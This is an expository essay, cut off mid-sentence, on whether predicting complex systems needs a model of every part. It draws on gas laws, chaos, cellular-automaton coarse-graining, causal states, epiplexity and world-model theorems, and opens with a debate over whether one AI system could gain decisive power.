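# Does predicting a complex system require a model of all its parts, or are compressed regularities enough?

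## The question and the terms it needs

A complex system is one whose behaviour arises from many interacting parts, such as traders in a market, voters in an electorate or parcels of air in the atmosphere. Some forecasters model the parts and the rules each part follows, then run the model forward to get a prediction. Others look for a stable relation between a few measurable quantities and predict from that, without modelling every part. The choice also matters for artificial intelligence, because how much a predictor must represent affects how much computing power ("compute") it needs, and therefore how far one AI system could get ahead of everyone else.

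George Hotz, founder of the driver-assistance company comma.ai, drew that connection in an August blog post (geohot, 2023). He imagines someone who trains a huge model on all the historical stock market data, buys whatever it expects to rise and spends the profits on more processors. He points out that hedge funds already do this, and most of the people in them are not billionaires. He argues that this is because the model would have to include "all the computers playing the market", as well as the hedge fund managers. Some of those computers may be modeling you. A program that plays the board game Go also faces a computer, but that computer is outside the game, because a Go board is far too small to contain one and the rules never grow more complex.

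Hotz's premise is that a predictor good enough to beat the market must represent the other participants, including the machines. He infers that the strategy dominates only for someone with more compute than the whole market. He then extends this from markets to the world at large and concludes that no AI system will suddenly overpower the rest (his word is "FOOM") without a large majority of all compute. He expects compute to follow a power law, with a few large owners and many small ones, so that nobody holds such a majority. The two exceptions he allows are a trick, known to a single group, that multiplies efficiency by something like 10²⁰, and a legal cap on training compute that one party breaks.

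The step from having to model a rival's computer to needing more compute than the rival rests on an unstated assumption that modelling a computer takes roughly as much compute as running it. If a simple summary predicts the rival nearly as well, the system needs far less compute. The premise and the inference can also fail separately. Even if nobody needs to model traders one by one, competition may still keep any single system from dominating the market. And even if beating the market does take a model of everyone in it, a system could gain power outside the market. The section on markets and opponents tests the premise, and the section on the speed of AI progress covers the inference.

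The simplest case for the opposing view is a gas in a sealed container. Its micro state, the full list of what every part is doing, comes to six numbers per molecule (three for position, three for velocity), and one mole of gas has about 6 × 10²³ molecules. Nobody needs the list to find the pressure. The ideal gas law gives it as

p = nRT / V,

where n is the quantity of gas in moles, T the absolute temperature, V the volume and R a constant. One mole at 0 °C in 22.4 litres has a pressure of about 101,000 pascals, which is ordinary atmospheric pressure. Temperature, volume and quantity are macro variables: each describes the gas as a whole. Together they form a sufficient summary, meaning that they predict the quantity of interest as well as the full micro state would. They are sufficient for pressure, in a thin gas that has settled down. For the question of where one particular molecule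 will be in a second's time they are useless.

Hotz would not dispute any of this. He writes in the same post, "Almost nothing predicting the world operates at the atom level." So the disagreement is only about whether traders average out as molecules do. They may not, because people, unlike molecules, change their behaviour in response to forecasts about themselves. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls social systems "reflexive" because participants' beliefs about the state of the system change that state.

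Experts often predict well from a few cues, which is another argument against full modelling. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, describes a photograph of a diver in mid-air. An experienced observer can tell from the diver's posture and alignment that the dive will probably score well. This seems to support compressed regularities, the stable relations that predict an outcome without tracking the parts that produce it, but Oh uses the example to illustrate the opposite. The observer also expects a splash and knows what would happen if the pool were empty, and Oh attributes all of these judgements to an internal model of how the world works. The example can support both views because they answer different questions.

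### Three questions that the dispute runs together

This question contains three narrower ones. The first is whether a predictor must represent each participant in the system. The second is whether it must represent any state of the system, along with the dynamics by which that state changes. If it must, the third is whether the representation has to be explicit or can be implicit. An explicit representation is a separate component that someone can inspect and run forward. In an implicit one, the same information is spread through a network or a habit of action and can be recovered only by analysis.

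A station supervisor might correctly guess, on most mornings, how crowded her platform will be in ten minutes without following any individual passenger. She has a sense of how many people are waiting and of how that number rises while the entry gates are busy and falls when a train leaves. Suppose 300 people are waiting, 40 more arrive each minute, and a train that will take 350 of them is due. In ten minutes the platform will hold about 350 people, or 700 if the control room cancels the train. The supervisor never does this sum and could not write down the rule behind it, yet her guess roughly doubles when she hears of the cancellation. She is tracking the state of the platform and how it changes, but she has no model of each passenger and no explicit model of the crowd.

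A colleague who knows only that the platform is packed at 8:20 on weekdays has a compressed regularity but no model of the dynamics. On most mornings his forecast is as good as hers. An engineer who puts the sum into a spreadsheet has an explicit model, but it still doesn't represent individual passengers.

People arguing about this question often prove one of these things and claim another. The gas law shows that a predictor can ignore the participants, but it relates quantities at a single moment, so it leaves open whether forecasting a changing system takes some model of state and dynamics. Showing that a predictor has an internal model of dynamics also does not show that the model contains every participant. Hotz himself cites MuZero, a game-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, as a system with a dynamics model. That model is explicit but heavily compressed. As Oh describes it,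 MuZero turns recent observations into an internal state, predicts the next internal state and the reward for each move it considers, and estimates how good the resulting position is. The internal state keeps what matters for choosing a move, and training never requires MuZero to reconstruct what is on the screen.

### What counts as a world model

Much of the literature frames the question as whether a predictor needs a "world model", and the answer depends on which definition one adopts. The survey *World Models* (2026) reports that no definition is universally accepted. The term covers both video generators that do not represent actions and the learned simulators that agents use for planning.

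The strictest version comes from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*. They describe an environment by its states, the actions open to an agent, and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a taken in state s leads to state s′. A world model is any approximation P̂ of that function whose error stays within a fixed bound:

|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε.

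The model has to cover what each action would lead to, not just the current state. It need not be a separate component, and Richens and colleagues are chiefly interested in models implicit in an agent's policy, the rule by which it picks its actions.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require a world model only to represent the current state. Their example is a network that steers a robot vacuum cleaner from camera images. If some simple function of the network's internal activity gives the robot's position on a floor plan, the network contains a world model of the room, even if it can't predict what a left turn would do. In 2017 researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one neuron in it that tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. When they held the neuron at zero, the network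 wrote negative text, and when they held it at one, the text was positive. Li and colleagues count that single neuron as a world model of part of the writer's state of mind.

They are stricter about evidence and judge whether a system has a model by how it works inside. Accurate prediction is not enough, in their view, because a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe by looking up the move sequence in a table. They also do not count a model as "learned" if an equally simple function could have read the same information straight from the input data.

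*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) defines a world model loosely, as any learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Zhu adds that a world model need not capture every aspect of its environment, and writers with stricter definitions mostly agree. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model accurate only where the task requires it can still support good control.

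In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) defines a world model as a compression of the physical world's state transitions under limited computing resources. The team would reserve the term for systems that represent state, model how it changes and produce testable predictions. It argues that a small organisation with clear rules might be modelled this way, but that a whole nation could not, however accurate the predictor, because a nation's members respond to forecasts and its conditions keep changing.

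Suppose an analyst fits a regression to polls and past results, and it forecasts elections well. Whether this shows that good forecasting can do without a world model depends on what counts as a world model, though the forecasts are the same in each case. By Richens and colleagues' definition it does, since the regression contains no transition function. By Zhu's definition the regression is arguably a world model, as is nearly every predictor that works, so the question is settled by definition, without any evidence. Li and colleagues would ask what the regression computes that was not already plain in the polls, and the answer is probably very little.

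From here on, "world model" means an internal representation of a system's state and of how that state changes, which can be used to work out what would happen next. This definition is close to the strict end because a world model must include dynamics, though it can be implicit, like the station supervisor's. The predictor doesn't have to act on anything, so a program that steps the atmosphere forward hour by hour qualifies, as it can for Chu and colleagues. In their gradation, a predictor that is accurate one step ahead becomes a simulator when its steps can be chained without errors overwhelming the prediction, when changing an action or a starting assumption changes the outcome in a sensible direction, and when the results respect the laws of the domain.

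In this usage, "a model" and "compression" partly overlap, because every workable world model leaves out almost everything. A world model keeps a state and a way to update it over time, while a compressed regularity keeps only the relationship between a few measurements and the outcome.

### Shift, intervention and error

The supervisor and her colleague do equally well until something changes. A distribution shift is a change between learning and use in the conditions that generate the data, such as a new timetable or a new kind of voter. Chu and colleagues argue that learned regularities are weak because most machine learning, like everyday habit, relies on the future resembling the past. Forecasters therefore prefer to judge a method out-of-sample, on data not used to build it. This is only a partial safeguard, because the held-out data may come from the same conditions as the data used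 to build the method.

An intervention sets a variable from outside, whereas an observation only records its value. Suppose that station staff close the entry gates whenever the platform gets dangerously full. Closed gates then coincide with crowding in the station's records, so anyone who sees them closed should expect a packed platform. But closing the gates on a quiet morning would make the platform emptier. Yu and colleagues write the two quantities as P(future | history) and P(future | history, do(action)), where "do" marks an action that someone imposes. We can estimate the second from past records only if nothing unrecorded influenced both the choice of action and what followed, and if the records contain enough cases of that action. The distinction matters to someone deciding whether to close the gates, but not to a forecaster who only wants to know whether the platform will be full.

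The usual measure of accuracy for probability forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If a forecaster gives 90% to an event that happens, 70% to one that does not, and 20% to another that does not, the squared errors are 0.01, 0.49 and 0.04, and the score is their mean, 0.18. Lower scores are better, zero is perfect, and someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Some older studies add the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score and gives a scale from 0 to 2.

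No forecaster can expect a score of zero on events that are uncertain given what anyone can know beforehand. If an event has probability p on the available information and the forecaster states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The p(1 − p) term is irreducible error, which remains even for the best possible predictor with that information. The (q − p)² term is the error the forecaster adds by saying q instead of p. For an event with a true chance of 70%, the irreducible error is 0.21. A forecaster who says 90% adds 0.04, for an expected score of 0.25, the same as one who says 50%. A more detailed model of the same information can reduce only (q − p)². To get an expected score below 0.21, the forecaster needs new information, and tracking individual participants helps only if it reveals something that the summary had lost.

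## When a short description predicts as well as a full simulation

A simulation of every part of a system can go wrong even with perfect rules, because nobody can measure the starting point exactly. In a chaotic system, small measurement errors multiply at a roughly steady rate until the forecast is no better than a guess.

Write δ for the error at the start and λ for its growth rate, so that after a time t the error is δe^(λt). The forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the most that the user can put up with. Setting δe^(λT) equal to Δ and solving for T gives the forecast horizon:

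T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

If errors double every two days, λ is (ln 2)/2, or about 0.35 per day. A forecaster who knows today's temperature to within 0.1 °C and can tolerate an error of 3.2 °C can forecast ten days ahead, the time it takes the error to double five times. Each tenfold improvement in measurement accuracy adds (1/λ) ln 10, or about 6.6 days. Extending this forecast by thirty days requires measurements about 33,000 times as accurate. A faster computer doesn't help, because the error is in the data. The formula may overestimate how far ahead we can forecast, since it assumes that errors of every size grow at the same rate, and in turbulent air the smallest errors may grow fastest.

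In 2016, the machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence argued from limits of this kind that there is probably a limit on how intelligent anything can be. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes his argument at length. He writes that uncertainty accumulates as a forecast extends further ahead, and that beyond some point more computing power doesn't help. Part of the uncertainty comes from the model, because any workable model simplifies the world, and he thinks reducing this part takes exponentially more computation. He compares intelligence to precision in machining, which engineers can improve but never make infinite.

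The paper that quotes him accepts that prediction has limits, but argues that this doesn't show that humans are close to those limits, or that a machine would take long to go from below human level to well above it. The horizon formula supports this reply because it gives the rate at which returns diminish, but not where human forecasters are on the curve. Lawrence's argument is strongest against the idea that a machine could foresee events in detail years ahead by thinking harder. It is weaker against a machine that forecasts a few days ahead, acts and then measures again, because each new measurement resets the error.

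The horizon also applies only to the quantity the forecaster is predicting. According to *Prediction* (2010), the path of each molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but the office's temperature an hour from now is still easy to forecast.

### Irreducible rules with predictable summaries

The physicist Stephen Wolfram described an obstacle to prediction that remains even when someone knows the rules and the starting point perfectly. His standard examples are elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. At every step, each cell's next colour depends only on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells have eight possible colourings, and a rule assigns black or white to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered 0 to 255.

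Some of these automata can be predicted without running every step. In *A New Kind of Science*, Wolfram compares the repetitive ones to the orbit of an idealised planet, where a formula gives the state after any number of steps. Others, such as rule 30, produce patterns that look random. It seems that one has to run the automaton for a million steps, or do an equivalent amount of work, to find the millionth row. Wolfram calls such systems computationally irreducible.

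Wolfram argues in *Can AI Solve Science?* that predicting a system is itself a computation. Under his Principle of Computational Equivalence, that computation is at most as sophisticated as the system's own, so neither a person nor an AI can systematically jump ahead of the system. He adds that every irreducible system has infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, aspects that can be predicted with limited effort, and that science mostly works within them. He had given these pockets less weight in *A New Kind of Science*, where he wrote that a great many systems have only a "small superficial amount" of reducibility. His view that most complicated-looking automata are irreducible is a hypothesis based on numerical experiments.

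Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, searched for such pockets systematically. They divide the row into blocks of N cells. By running the automaton for N steps on every possible stretch of three blocks, they work out what the middle block turns into. They then choose a way to shrink each block to a single cell, which throws information away, and test whether the shrunken row follows a rule of its own. It does if any two stretches that look alike after shrinking also lead to results that look alike after shrinking. With f for N steps of the original automaton, P for the shrinking and g for the new rule, the test is

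P(f(a)) = g(P(a)) for every starting row a.

When the test succeeds, shrinking first and then running g gives the same answer as running the original and then shrinking the result, but takes less computation. Israeli and Goldenfeld accepted only exact matches.

Rule 146, for example, turns a cell black if the left neighbour, the cell and the right neighbour are black-black-black, black-white-white or white-white-black, and white otherwise. The resulting pattern looks random. Each block of three cells can be replaced with a single cell that is black only if all three were black. Three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row one step earlier, which can come only from seven, and so on. A block is therefore all black after three steps exactly when it and the blocks on either side were all black at the start. This means the blocks follow rule 128, with one step for every three steps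 of rule 146. Rule 128 is one of the simplest of the 256 rules, and under it black regions shrink from their edges at a constant rate.

The summary can stay the same even when a small change to the starting cells greatly alters the detail. Israeli and Goldenfeld changed a few cells in a starting row of rule 146, and the difference spread without limit. The two shrunken histories stayed identical because the original cells and their replacements both shrink to white.

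Israeli and Goldenfeld found summaries for 240 of the 256 rules, including rules from all four of Wolfram's classes of complexity. The 16 failures were rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, together with their mirror images and colour reversals. The researchers suspect they failed because of limited computing power rather than a deeper obstacle, since the number of ways to shrink a block grows very rapidly with its size. With two colours in the summary, there are 65,534 ways to shrink a four-cell block and more than four billion ways to shrink a five-cell block.

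One of the successes is a crude model of traffic. In rule 184, each black cell is a car, which moves one cell to the right if that cell is empty and otherwise stays put. If we record only how many cars are in each pair of cells, the resulting summary follows its own exact rule. The summary keeps the stretches of empty road, free-flowing traffic and jams, but not the positions of individual cars.

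Rule 110 is a harder test because, with a suitable starting row, it can carry out any computation, so no algorithm can answer every question about its long-run behaviour. Israeli and Goldenfeld found a predictable summary of it, but only by using a five-cell pattern that can never appear after the start. Their summary turns that pattern into a black cell and every other five-cell pattern into a white one, so the summarised row is all white after one step and stays white. They call this result trivial. They had more success with a 14-colour automaton that can also carry out any computation, after choosing convenient values for the entries missing from its published rule table. A four-colour summary of this automaton tracks three types of persistent structure and ignores the rest.

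Later accounts draw stronger conclusions from rule 110. *Prediction* describes it as becoming relatively simple and predictable, and *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) extends the lesson to all natural and social sciences with an empirical basis. Israeli and Goldenfeld's earlier letter on the same work, *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, claimed only that complex physical systems can be predictable at some level of description.

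Using blocks of two cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could shrink about a third of the 256 rules to two colours. When they tried the same with random four-colour automata, only about one in 16 million worked. They attribute the difference to the table of block outcomes, which contains no more information than the original rule. For four-cell blocks, the table has 4,096 entries, but eight black-or-white choices generate all of them, so it has many regularities that a summary can use. They conjecture, from numerical evidence and without a proof, that almost every automaton has a summary at a large enough scale. Because their explanation depends on every cell following the same rule, the result may not extend to people, who do not all follow the same one.

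### A thousand people and one count

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 people, nobody who adopts a new product gives it up. Each week, everyone who has not adopted it independently does so with a probability that depends only on the share who have. Suppose that probability is 0.01 plus 0.4 times the share. When 200 people have adopted, each of the other 800 adopts that week with probability 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.09. The expected number of new adopters is 72, with a standard deviation of about 8.

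The micro state is the list of which of the 1,000 people have adopted. It has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible values, while the count of adopters has 1,001. Once a forecaster knows the count, the full list doesn't improve the forecast of the count for next week or any later week. The forecaster still expects 72 new adopters next week and is just as unsure of the exact number. The count is therefore a sufficient summary of the list for predicting future counts, but not for determining whether a particular person has adopted.

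Probability theorists call the condition behind this lumpability. Sort the full states into groups, here by their count. The process is lumpable if, for any two full states x and y in the same group and for every group B,

P(next state is in B | x) = P(next state is in B | y).

The probability of moving to each other group depends only on the current group. Israeli and Goldenfeld used the deterministic version of this test.

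Now suppose one of the 1,000 is a popular television presenter, and once she has adopted, everyone else's weekly probability of adopting rises by ten percentage points. If she is among the 200 adopters, each of the remaining 800 people adopts with probability 0.19, so the forecaster should expect 152 new adopters. If she isn't, the expected number is still 72. The count of adopters is therefore no longer sufficient to predict adoption.

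The forecaster can fix the summary by adding whether the presenter has adopted. The new summary combines this with the number of adopters among the other 999 people, so it has 2 × 1,000 = 2,000 possible values. The forecaster doesn't need to model how the presenter thinks, because she adopts with the same probability as everyone else. If her choice depended on a sponsor's offer, the summary would also have to include the offer.

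The size of the summary depends much more on the number of different kinds of influence than on the number of people. Ten presenters with ten different effects bring it to about a million values, because the forecaster has to know which of them have adopted. If the ten have identical effects, the forecaster only needs to count how many of them have adopted, separately from everyone else, and the summary has 10,901 values. If all 1,000 people have different effects, the forecaster needs the full list.

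An inexact summary can also be good enough. If the presenter's adoption raised everyone's probability of adopting by only a tenth of a percentage point, leaving her out would change the forecast by less than one person, while the total varies randomly by about eight. So whether Hotz is right that a market predictor must include the other computers depends on how different they are from each other and how much each one can move the total.

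### Summaries of the past

The adoption example hands the forecaster a list of states. Real forecasters usually have only a record of past observations, and have to decide what to keep from it. The physicists James Crutchfield and Cosma Shalizi developed a general answer. Put two pasts in the same group if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow:

P(future | past 1) = P(future | past 2).

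A causal state is a group of pasts that all give the same probabilities for the future. Knowing the current causal state lets a forecaster predict as well as knowing the whole past would, and no coarser grouping would predict as well. The current causal state and the next observation together determine the next causal state, so the forecaster can update the state without going back to the record.

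A hypothetical lamp flashes red or green, and greens always come in pairs. Unless a pair is half finished, the lamp is equally likely to flash red or to begin a pair of greens. After a red and one green, the next flash must be green, but after a red and two greens, either colour is equally likely. Predicting later flashes requires knowing only whether a pair is half finished, so there are two causal states, however long the record gets.

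A forecaster who sees only the last ten flashes, all green, can't tell which state the lamp is in. Another forecaster, who tracks whether the number of greens since the last red flash is odd or even, always knows. One bit is enough for her, provided it records this parity and she updates it at every flash. Because it tracks the lamp's state, that bit is a very small world model. Researchers have since found similar summaries inside trained neural networks.

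A practical drawback of causal states is that some processes have infinitely many of them, because by definition they must summarize the past well enough for every question about the future. A forecaster with a narrower question can often use fewer groups. Israeli and Goldenfeld came to the related conclusion about their automata that the system determines which summaries work, and the investigator's interests determine which of those to use.

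### Better prediction is shorter coding

Log loss can also be used to measure how useful a summary is. It gives a forecaster a penalty of −log₂ p, where p is the probability the forecaster assigned to what then happened. The penalty is 1 if p was one half and 3 if p was one eighth. Like the Brier score, log loss is lowest on average for a forecaster who states the true probabilities, but it penalizes confident mistakes more severely and has no upper limit.

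The forecaster's total log loss is also the size, in bits, of the file that her probabilities would produce if they were used to compress the sequence. Compression gives short codes to likely outcomes and long codes to unlikely ones. The best code length for an outcome of probability p is −log₂ p bits, and standard methods get very close to this over a long sequence. Any reduction in her log loss therefore makes the file smaller by the same number of bits.

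In the long run, two-thirds of the lamp's flashes are green. An encoding based only on this fact needs 0.58 bits for each green flash and 1.58 for each red one, an average of about 0.92 bits per flash. An encoding that tracks the green pairs needs one bit when either colour could come next, which is two-thirds of the time, and none when a pair is half finished, so it averages 0.67. A record of 9,000 flashes takes about 8,260 bits with the first method and 6,000 with the second. No method can average fewer than 6,000 bits for a record of this length, and that minimum is the lamp's irreducible error expressed as file size.

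A fair comparison also counts the length of the method. Otherwise a table of all 9,000 flashes would seem to predict them perfectly without using any bits. Statisticians therefore add the bits needed to write down the model to the bits needed to write down the data with the model's help, and prefer the model with the smallest total. This is the principle of minimum description length. The rule about pairs lowers the total because it is short and saves more than 2,000 bits, while a table of the flashes is about as long as the data and saves nothing.

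In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed an extreme version of this idea. His ideal predictor uses every computer program that could have produced the observations so far. It gives each program a weight that halves with every extra bit of length, then averages their predictions using these weights. If a program of K bits describes the true process, the predictor's total log loss over all time is at most about K bits worse than that of someone who knew the process from the start.

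The guarantee assumes that some program can compute the true process's probabilities and that computation is unlimited. No real computer can carry out the method, because it requires knowing which programs ever produce an output, and no algorithm can determine this in general. The method also ignores running time when it weights programs, which is often a mistake when a prediction is needed by a deadline. A short set of rules for a thousand traders, with a description of where each one started, could outweigh any statistical pattern even if it took longer than the age of the universe to run.

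### Predictors with limited compute

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, put the deadline into the definition. They consider only programs that finish within a time limit T, and among these they choose the program P* that makes the total

length of the program + expected log loss on the data

as small as possible. They call the length of P* the epiplexity of the data. It measures how much structure a predictor with that much computing time can extract. The log loss that remains is the time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this predictor. Both can change when T changes, even though the data are the same.

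The sharpest case comes from encryption, where a short program called a pseudorandom generator stretches a secret key into a much longer string of bits, for example 256 bits into a million. A predictor with unlimited time could try every key until it found the right one, then explain the whole string with just the program and the key. Finzi and colleagues prove that to a predictor with realistic limits, such a string has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. This bears on Hotz's argument, because if a trader timed her orders with such a generator, no rival without the key could predict the timing. Even a rival with more compute than the whole market would gain nothing there by trying to model her computer.

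Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity on other data by training neural networks and measuring how much information they absorb. A simple version of the measure adds up the gap between the network's loss throughout training and its final loss. The total is small for simple data, because the loss drops at once, and for random data, because the loss never drops. A long, steady fall in loss gives a large total, which means the network is learning a lot.

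They tried this on three of the elementary automata. Each network saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. Rule 15 repeats itself, and the network quickly learned to predict it. On rule 30 it made no progress. On rule 54, where recognisable structures move about and collide, the loss kept falling slowly throughout training, and the estimated epiplexity was high. All three programs are almost equally short and take the same amount of computation to run, so you can't tell from a program's length or running time how predictable its output will be.

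Israeli and Goldenfeld's search also found no useful summary of rule 30, one of 16 rules on which it failed. Two quite different methods have thus failed on rule 30, though neither failure proves that no useful summary exists. The number of steps matters too. When Finzi and colleagues asked for only eight steps of rule 30, a network learned to predict the result as well as possible. When it had to work backwards from the result to the starting row, it never reached the best possible prediction.

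Missing information about the parts can also increase the computation needed for prediction. In another experiment, the network had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on a row of 32 cells, with some of the starting cells hidden. It learned to narrow down the hidden cells from the part of the result it had already seen, but the computation needed for this grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as though the network were trying every possible combination. The program that generated the data did not have to infer any cells, because it had all of them from the start. A predictor may therefore need abilities that the system lacks. Finzi and colleagues compare this to a murder mystery, whose author can choose the culprit first while the reader has to work out who it is.

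Wolfram gave a network with about 800,000 parameters the first half of an automaton's history and tested whether it could predict the rest. After training on 32 million examples, it predicted the simple regions well and the complicated ones only roughly. After a small error, its later predictions got worse. Rough predictions would be enough for a forecaster who needed only the broad pattern, so Wolfram's test is stricter than most practical forecasting.

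The most surprising of these results is that a shortcut can need a longer description than the full simulation it replaces. John Conway's Game of Life, a two-dimensional automaton, shows how this can happen. Its rule fits in a sentence or two, and anyone with enough computing time can predict a board by applying the rule repeatedly. A predictor without that time has to recognise the objects that appear on the board, such as stationary blocks and the small moving patterns called gliders, and to know how fast they travel and what happens when they collide. This takes less computation but a much longer description. Finzi and colleagues have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, so they looked for it experimentally in rule 54.

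Finzi and colleagues compared a network that predicted the final row directly with one that wrote out the intermediate rows first. At low levels of compute, the direct network did better, and its epiplexity rose with more compute, probably because it was learning to recognise more kinds of structure. Above a certain level, the step-by-step network suddenly overtook it, and the total description length and epiplexity both dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think the step-by-step network had probably found the short rule and was running it.

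The best predictor changed from a long list of regularities to a short simulation as compute increased. Finzi and colleagues regard this as unusual, because it requires a simple rule that a network can discover and has enough compute to run. With natural data, they expect more compute to reveal more structure. Nobody has a short rule for simulating a market or an electorate, so the practical choice is usually between summaries of different lengths.

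## Theorems that a capable agent must contain a model

In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot needs no internal representation of the world, because it can look at the world when it needs to. Several theorists have tried to prove the opposite, at least for agents that perform well enough. They infer what an agent knows from how it acts. Their proofs differ in how capable the agent must be and how much of a model it must contain.

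### The good regulator theorem

The oldest of these results comes from cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, consider a regulator that responds to a system. The state of the system, S, and the regulator's response, R, together fix an outcome, Z. For a thermostat, S is the weather, R is the heater setting and Z is the room temperature. Conant and Ashby call the regulator successful if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which they measure by its entropy:

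H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z).

Entropy is zero when the same outcome always occurs, and it rises as the outcomes spread out.

Suppose that in some state the regulator picks at random between two responses that lead to different outcomes. If it always picked the response whose outcome is at least as common overall as the other, the distribution of outcomes would become more uneven and its entropy would fall. So a regulator that minimises the entropy of outcomes never randomises between responses with different outcomes. It could still randomise between responses with the same outcome, but Conant and Ashby rule this out as unnecessary complexity. That leaves exactly one response to each state, so the response is a function of the state, R = h(S).

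*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) gives an example with three equally likely states. In two of them the regulator always produces outcome A, and in the third it produces A or B with equal probability. A then occurs five times in six, and the entropy of the outcome is 0.65 bits. If the regulator produced A in all three states, the entropy would be zero.

Conant and Ashby call the function h a model. Their proof shows at most that h is a homomorphism, a mapping that can merge many states into one. They nevertheless write that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which suggests that each state has its own response. A heater with only an on/off switch merges all possible weather into two classes. In a deep cellar that stays at the same temperature with the heater off, the best regulator never turns it on. Its response is constant, and a constant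 is still a function of the weather, so under the theorem a switch that is always off counts as a model of the weather. Richens and colleagues therefore dismiss the theorem as evidence of modelling.

Low entropy is also a strange measure of success, since a thermostat that reliably held a room at 177 °C would score very well. The function relates a response to a state at a single moment and doesn't describe how the state changes. Conant and Ashby concluded that to regulate its owner's survival efficiently, a brain must learn by forming models of its environment. Their proof supports only the much weaker claim that an efficient regulator does not randomise without a reason.

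In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a related result in control engineering, the internal model principle, which does involve change over time. They showed that if a feedback controller is to cancel a persistent disturbance completely, even when its designer has got the details of the machine slightly wrong, it must contain something that generates the same pattern as the disturbance. A car's cruise control on a steady slope needs only a running total of past speed errors, because once the error has gone, the total stays constant, as the pull of the slope does. A ship's stabiliser in a regular swell needs an oscillator with the same period as the waves. The running total is a very simple model, though, and the cruise control has no map of the road. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, argues that this principle and the good regulator theorem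 both define "internal model" so loosely that the term covers systems that don't use one.

### What an agent has to remember

John Wentworth's *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) identifies a further flaw in the original theorem. Conant and Ashby describe a regulator that works from indirect information, but their proof is about one that sees the state perfectly and so has no need to reconstruct it.

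Wentworth's first repair gives the regulator a sensor reading, X, in place of the state. If the reading determines the state, the original argument still holds. If it doesn't, he changes the goal from low entropy to the highest expected payoff, and shows that the simplest optimal response depends only on P(S | X), the probability of each state given the reading. The regulator then behaves as if it estimated the state and acted on the estimate, though it may choose its response another way, such as by looking up each reading in a table.

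Wentworth adds a delay to show that the regulator must store an estimate. The reading arrives first, the regulator stores a note M of it, and only later does a second input reveal which decision it faces. For example, a market trader might read a long weather report in the evening and leave a note for her assistant. If the only decision is whether to put up an awning, which is worth doing when the chance of rain is above 40%, the note can be just "yes" or "no". If the assistant might face decisions that depend on whether the chance of rain is above 10%, 75% or any other figure, the note has to give the chance of rain. If some decisions also depend on the wind, the note has to cover wind and rain together.

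The proof is much the same. The note must distinguish between two readings if they call for different choices in at least one possible decision, which happens exactly when they imply different probabilities for S. The shortest adequate note makes no other distinctions, so it corresponds exactly to P(S | X). Causal states similarly group together pasts that have the same implications for the future.

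The result applies to an agent that decides optimally, has to remember something until later, keeps no more than it needs, and could face a wide enough range of decisions. Real agents meet the conditions about optimal choice and minimal memory only roughly. The range of decisions matters most, because it determines whether the agent stores one word or a full set of probabilities. Even the full set leaves out aspects of the world that affect none of the decisions.

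### Recovering probabilities from choices

Richens and colleagues drop the requirements of perfection and minimal memory. They assume a finite set of states, each reachable from every other, at least two actions, and fixed transition probabilities. The agent always sees which state it is in and never randomises.

In their framework, a simple goal is to bring about some state or action now, at the next step or eventually. They chain simple goals into sequences and join sequences with "or". The depth of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent must satisfy what they call a regret bound for every goal up to depth n:

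P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent succeeds).

If the best possible agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time and δ is 0.1, this agent must achieve it at least 54% of the time. The bound allows the agent to fail often at goals that even the best possible agent rarely achieves.

Richens and colleagues then show how an outsider can recover the transition probabilities by giving the agent goals and watching its first move. Imagine a robot in a building with a sticking door that opens on 30% of pushes, a figure the outsider doesn't know. The outsider tells the robot to push the door ten times, returning to it after each attempt, and offers two ways to succeed. The robot can bet that the door will open at most k times or that it will open more than k times, and its first action must signal its bet. Because the robot has to bet before it pushes the door, it can't find the answer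 by trying and must rely on what it learned earlier.

The number of openings, X, follows a binomial distribution. The best possible chance of winning is P(X ≤ k) for the first bet and P(X > k) for the second. With k = 2 the first bet has a 38% chance, so a perfect agent takes the second. With k = 3 the first bet has a 65% chance, so the agent switches to it. The outsider raises k from zero, sees the switch at three out of ten pushes, and estimates the probability at 0.3. By repeating this for every combination of state, action and result, he gets the whole transition function.

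A less competent robot gives a blurrier answer. If δ is 0.5, the bound allows it to take any bet with at least half the winning chance of the other. It may then switch at k = 2, 3 or 4, and the outsider's estimate could be anything from 0.2 to 0.4. In general, Richens and colleagues prove that the error of the recovered probability P̂ is at most

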